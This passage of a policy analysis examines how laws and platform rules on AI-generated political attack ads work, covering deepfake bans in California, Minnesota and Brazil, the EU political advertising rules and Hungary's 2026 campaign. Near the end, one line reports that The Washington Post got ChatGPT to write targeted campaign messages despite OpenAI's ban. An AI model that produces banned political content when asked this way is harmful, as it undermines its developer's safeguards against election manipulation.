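No total for the 2026 election seems to be available yet, but one case shows how the rules work. The Liberal Party complained about an apparently AI-made video posted by Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the full court confirmed an order that required the post's removal but granted only part of what the party wanted. The court's summary describes the video as negative campaigning before the official start and notes that it had no visible AI notice, so a missing label can be an issue in a removal case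 even in a country with a ban.

The fact-checking agency Lupa recorded a 308% increase in AI-made fake content in Brazil from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The increase doesn't show that the ban failed, because 2025 had no general or municipal elections and the software improved a great deal.

### How the legal tests compare

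| Rule | What counts as a banned fake | Must it hurt a candidate? | Parody | Who decides, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Looks authentic, but the event never happened | Yes, or be likely to | Legal with a notice | A judge, with no fixed deadline |
| California, AB 2655 | Much the same | Yes, or be likely to | Exempt but undefined | The platform, within 72 hours |
| Minnesota | Realistic enough to believe, made without consent | No, if meant to influence the election | No exemption, but a label can make it legal | Prosecutors and judges, with no fixed deadline |
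| Brazil, 2024 | A synthetic image or voice in a campaign | No | No stated exemption | Electoral judges, often within days |

The table covers only the rules on candidates; both California laws also protected election officials. Minnesota's intent requirement makes little difference to campaigns, since every campaign ad is meant to influence an election. The requirement mainly protects platforms and people who share a video for other reasons, which is why X could not show that the law threatened it.

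### The arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of the bans can point out that a label may not undo the damage a fabricated video does. A defamation suit may succeed, but usually long after the election. California's expert told the court that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for the government to counteract. The argument for a ban is most convincing for a realistic video released in the last few days before the election, too late for the target to reply or for voters to check it.

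Opponents argue that the harm is unproven. In California, the plaintiffs' expert testified that deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text, and the state's expert conceded that research was limited. Mendez still considered the risk serious enough to justify some regulation, so this argument alone would not have defeated the law.

A stronger objection is that platforms might remove legitimate criticism. California's AB 2655 exposed a platform to lawsuits for leaving a video up but had no penalty for taking down too much. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its reviewers would have to find out what any of at least 866 candidates had actually said. FIRE, a free-speech group, predicted that many complaints would be attempts to silence political opponents.

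Incumbents have reason to complain because they have a record for critics to attack. Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* reports that two Montana state lawmakers running in Republican primaries complained about mailers that showed them waving a pride flag. In August, after the June primaries, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said the complaints would be dismissed, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). A weak complaint can thus burden a critic throughout the campaign even if it fails.

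These objections are most serious when a platform has to decide within hours and faces a penalty for only one kind of mistake. A specialized electoral judge, as in Brazil, can better decide quickly and fairly. But the United States has no equivalent national system, and American courts would be unlikely to accept as much judicial control over campaign speech as Brazil allows.

### Attacks that a ban would not cover

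Even a ban that survived in court would leave most negative campaigning legal. Known AI ads made up less than 3% of American political ad spending in 2026. If half of all political ad spending went to attacks, and every known AI ad was an attack covered by the ban, the ban would affect about 5% of attack spending. The real share would be lower, because some of those ads were promotional or obvious jokes and others ran too early to be covered.

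Sponsors could also replace many of the banned ads with legal attacks. For example, they could quote the real posts that a synthetic James Talarico read aloud in a Texas ad. The song parody about him would probably be legal without changes under a test like Minnesota's.

In Hungary, the same test would probably have covered the fake video of Péter Magyar announcing pension cuts, but not the anti-Tisza cartoon, which had more than 50 times as many views. Brazil's ban is broader because it doesn't depend on whether a video looks real. A Brazilian campaign can still use AI to write a hundred versions of a harsh but accurate attack on an opponent's record, as long as the ads carry the required notice and don't imitate anyone's face or voice.

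## Platform rules: the end of paid political ads on Meta and Google in the EU

The EU regulates who pays for political ads and how they reach voters, whereas deepfake bans restrict what ads may show. Meta and Google responded to the EU rules by refusing to carry political ads there. In Hungary, this took away much of the governing party's paid reach, but hundreds of prohibited ads still got through, many from sponsors nobody could identify.

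### What the EU law requires

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It treats a message as political advertising if a party, candidate, officeholder or campaign group is behind it, unless the message is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else also counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or the making of a law. Personal opinions are exempt, and so is journalism that no outsider has paid for.

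The ad's publisher must label it as political and name the sponsor and anyone who controls the sponsor. A transparency notice must state how much the sponsor paid, whether the money came from inside the EU, and whether the publisher stopped an earlier version for breaking the rules. Online ads also go into a public archive for seven years.

Advertisers can use personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Profiling people by sensitive traits such as political opinions, religion or ethnicity is illegal even with consent. Parties can still send newsletters to their own members and subscribers.

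Sponsors and service providers face fines of up to 6% of their annual income or worldwide turnover. Privacy regulators can impose separate fines for illegal targeting.

The law applies the same rules to positive and negative ads. It requires a notice when AI helped choose who saw an ad, but not when AI made the ad. It could still affect how negative campaigns are. Naming the sponsor makes it harder for an unknown group to attack a candidate without being blamed, and the consent rule makes it more expensive to show an attack only to the opponent's supporters.

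### Why Meta and Google left

Google announced its withdrawal first. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, argued that the EU's definition of political advertising covered too many issues for Google to identify such ads reliably, and that no dependable data covered every local election in 27 countries. Google also expected important guidance to arrive late, and the European Commission published guidance only two days before the rules took effect, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

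Meta objected more to the limits on targeting. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) describes a choice between leaving the market and selling a product that would not work for advertisers and that regulators might still reject. Google finished its withdrawal on September 22, 2025, and Meta stopped delivering political ads on October 6. TikTok had banned them worldwide in 2019.

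The decision is easy to understand when the possible fines are compared with political ad revenue. A 6% fine on annual revenue of $160 billion, roughly Meta's in 2024, would be $9.6 billion. Hungary was an unusually large market for political ads, yet total spending on them there across Google and Meta was only about €10.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Krekó and Molnár's *The Houdini Ads*. In Foundation Max van der Stoel's *New EU rules on political ads*, one expert calls Meta's exit a logical business decision, while another calls it "malign compliance" because it satisfies the law while defeating its purpose. Some publishers were able to comply. Dutch media companies, for example, set up a shared website for transparency statements, according to *Political Ad Spend Tracker*.

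A company has to recognize political ads to ban them, just as it does to label them, so leaving did not solve the problem Google had complained about. But the ads it misses now run as ordinary commercial ads. Before the ban, Meta made political advertisers prove their identity and published what they spent, and an ad that passes as non-political avoids both requirements. The law was meant to make anonymity harder, but it led the two largest sellers to adopt a policy that gives political advertisers a reason to stay anonymous.

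### Paid ads in Hungary after the ban

Fidesz had more to lose from the end of paid political ads than any other party in Hungary. In the first nine months of 2025, the party, government agencies and their allies spent €9.2 million advertising on Google and Meta, 87% of all political advertising there, according to Political Capital.

Most of this advertising disappeared in October. The best-documented spender afterwards was the National Resistance Movement, the group behind many of the AI attacks on Péter Magyar. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) puts the group's spending at at least about €200,000 by late March, or roughly €35,000 a month. This understates what the whole Fidesz side spent, because it covers only one group and Meta reveals an ad's cost only after classifying it as political. But even ten times that monthly figure would be about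 a third of the earlier rate.

Paid delivery still greatly increased views of the videos that had it. Between October 10 and February 15, the group ran 94 ads for nine AI videos. Krekó and Molnár report that the four most popular had 65 million views between them, while comparable videos without advertising had between 14,000 and 57,000 each. Even if the group promoted the videos it expected to do best, that could hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Known spending on all nine videos was about €148,000, or €2.30 per thousand views of the top four. Meta classified 89 of the 94 ads as political, but only after the sponsor had bought most of the audience it wanted.

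Candidates also advertised under their own names. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 ads between January 1 and 25, and Meta caught only 19. Many were mild. One candidate promoted a salt cave, and another praised the government's cap on utility bills. The Tisza opponents of the four most active advertisers had bought no ads, so the ban put the candidates who obeyed it at a disadvantage on Facebook.

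Political ads also ran in the Netherlands despite Meta's ban. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam checked about 7,000 Dutch ads from early 2026 and found more than 500 from parties or local candidates, according to DutchNews' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*. Many stayed up for almost a week, although the accounts could identify themselves to Meta as political parties.

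### How sponsors got around removals

Voltsichina and colleagues followed the four anonymous pages that targeted Pest County No. 5. Meta became much stricter with the largest, "Not Our War", as the election approached. It removed one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of 233 in February and 65 of 76 in March. But it dealt with each ad separately, and the sponsors bought new ones. In 111 of 116 cases, when an ad from the "Dog Adventures" page ended, another for the same video appeared that day or the next.

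Sponsors also changed the videos. After Meta removed one about a conscripted father for its violence, the sponsor ran a new version that opened with the mother's ultrasound scan instead of a helicopter being shot down. When Meta began removing the video as political, which no edit could fix, the sponsor went back to the original version. Another video reappeared on a day-old page the day Meta finished removing it from the old one, then ran there for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts.

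Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that enforcement repeatedly set sponsors back but did not stop them. Cheap production makes each removal less of a setback, because a sponsor who loses a video can quickly make another. Meta could make removals harder to recover from by banning the advertiser or blocking every copy of a removed video.

Meta still did better than the other platforms. It removed 61% of the ads Political Capital reported, while Google removed none of the 15 reported to it and did not reply. TikTok said it had found no current violations by a reported network of 105 accounts, but did not explain how it had checked.

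Hungary had no working authority to enforce the EU regulation during the campaign, according to Liberties, and the Irish regulator is responsible for Meta. A sponsor who ignored the law therefore faced little risk of a fine and stood to lose little more than an ad.

### The move to unpaid posts

Fidesz had prepared for a campaign without ads. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) describes Fight Club, a private Facebook group of about 60,000 supporters who received instructions on which posts to like and share. Journalists also uncovered some 2,000 fake pages and profiles that promoted Fidesz politicians. The party and its allies published many short videos, which Facebook's software tends to favor. On TikTok, the main risk seems to have been covert payments to small influencers. TikTok bans such payments, but outsiders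 can rarely see them.

These substitutes were a poor replacement for advertising. Political Capital found that the organized supporters increased the reach of posts only modestly, and that evading the ban did not make up for the lost ads either. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts got 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. The Polish analysts cited in Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026) also thought the ban had shifted the online balance toward Magyar.

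The ban was not the only reason for the shift. In June 2025, months before the ban took effect, more Hungarians already expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. MCC Brussels, a think tank with close ties to Orbán's government, argues that Facebook limited the unpaid reach of Orbán's account by classifying it as a political page, according to The European Conservative's *Facebook Rules ‘Tilt Playing Field’ Against Orbán*. If so, part of the gap in interactions reflects Facebook's rules rather than what voters thought of the posts.

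Losing paid ads could make a campaign more negative even as fewer people see its messages. An advertiser can buy a thousand views of a promotional video for about the same price as a thousand views of an attack. But an unpaid post depends on people sharing it, and attacks often get more engagement. Krekó and Molnár list harsher rhetoric among the ways the government side adapted, because outrage spreads further. However, Fidesz had been running harsh attacks for years, and nobody seems to have compared the tone of its posts before and after the ban.

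### Newcomers and incumbents

In Hungary the ban helped the challenger, Tisza, because the incumbent had bought nearly all the ads. UTS (2026) reports that journalists at Lakmusz considered the ban's overall effect positive for this reason. But Tisza was an unusual newcomer because its leader could attract millions of views for free. Little-known candidates don't have that audience. In the United States, cheap Facebook ads allowed many state legislative candidates who could not afford television to advertise.

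Elsewhere in Europe, established moderate parties may lose the most from the ban. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, examined ten countries and found that center-left and center-right parties accounted for at least half of political spending on Meta in eight of them. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the ban probably helped the far-right AfD in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, because mainstream parties had relied more on ads. This is plausible, but the AfD was growing before the ban, and a single election isn't enough to separate the ban's effect from that earlier growth.

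A ban on paid ads hurts politicians who were buying them more than those who already have an audience. If provocative politicians build audiences more easily, the ban favors them, whether they are in government or opposition.

### What American platforms and broadcasters allow

Meta and Google still sell political ads in the United States. They deal with AI in these ads through disclosure rules they introduced before the 2024 election. The table shows the main rules of the four large platforms.

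| Platform | Paid political ads in the US | Rule on AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Allowed | Since 2023, election advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic people or events |
| Meta | Allowed | Since 2024, political advertisers must disclose realistic AI images, video or audio of people or events |
| X | Allowed since 2023 | Bans misleading fakes likely to cause harm and labels some AI content |
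| TikTok | Banned, including payments to creators | Users must label realistic AI content |

These rules leave the cost of making and delivering an attack almost unchanged. They can discourage an attack only if voters notice the disclosure and hold it against the sponsor. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) notes that the Republican ad in which a synthetic James Talarico reads his old posts had an "AI-generated" notice in small type in a corner. Enforcement can also be erratic. In Hungary, fact-checkers reported three Facebook pages for unlabeled AI videos of politicians. Meta removed two of the pages instead of labeling the videos, and apparently did nothing about the third.

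American broadcasters have less freedom over political ads than online platforms do. The Communications Act of 1934 gives a station "no power of censorship" over a candidate's ad, so that station owners cannot use their licenses to favor one side. A station must also sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office. Because stations cannot edit a candidate's words, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that they cannot be sued for libel over those words.

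The protection applies when the candidate's own voice or picture appears in the ad. Federal candidates meet this condition when they include the spoken approval required of them. Reuters describes an ad for Ken Paxton's primary campaign in which an AI-made version of Senator John Cornyn dances with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. If the ad included Paxton's spoken approval, a station would have had to run it unchanged. A station could have refused an ad from an outside group such as Citizens for Sanity, and it can be sued if it runs a defamatory ad from such a group.

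On television, then, the law makes fabricated attacks riskier to deliver for outside groups than for candidates. Most other rules, including AI labels and Minnesota's threat of losing office, put more of the risk on candidates.

### What AI developers allow

AI companies could make attacks more expensive to produce by refusing to help with them. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bans political campaigning, whether it praises a candidate or attacks one. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 and now mainly prohibits deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Under its policy, a campaign can get help with an honest criticism of an opponent's voting record but not with a fabricated confession.

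There is little public evidence on how well such rules work. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden in the month before the 2024 election. The figure doesn't show how many requests got past the filter or how many came from campaigns. It is harder to enforce rules on text, because a request for a speech or fundraising email can look like any other writing request. In 2023 The Washington Post got ChatGPT to write campaign messages for specific groups of voters despite OpenAI's ban.

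Most American political consultants now use AI tools for work every week, so developers have clearly not kept AI out of campaigning, though some of that use was surely within their rules. A campaign blocked by one developer's tool can switch to another company's product or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. A developer's rule significantly hinders a campaign only when the best alternative is noticeably worse.

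### The EU's label for deepfakes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an AI notice, which the political advertising law does not. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. For obvious satire or fiction, a discreet notice is enough. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The Act's duty to disclose deepfakes should now apply, since its start date was August 2, 2026, but that was almost four months after the Hungarian election. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI companies more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not propose delaying the disclosure duty.

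The duty covers unpaid posts as well as ads, which matters now that so much campaigning in the EU is unpaid. But the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The video of a Hungarian soldier's execution looked real, but the soldier was invented, so a court would have to decide whether it resembled an existing person or event. Another difficulty is that the duty falls on whoever used the AI to make the video, and in Pest County No. 5 nobody has found out who that was.
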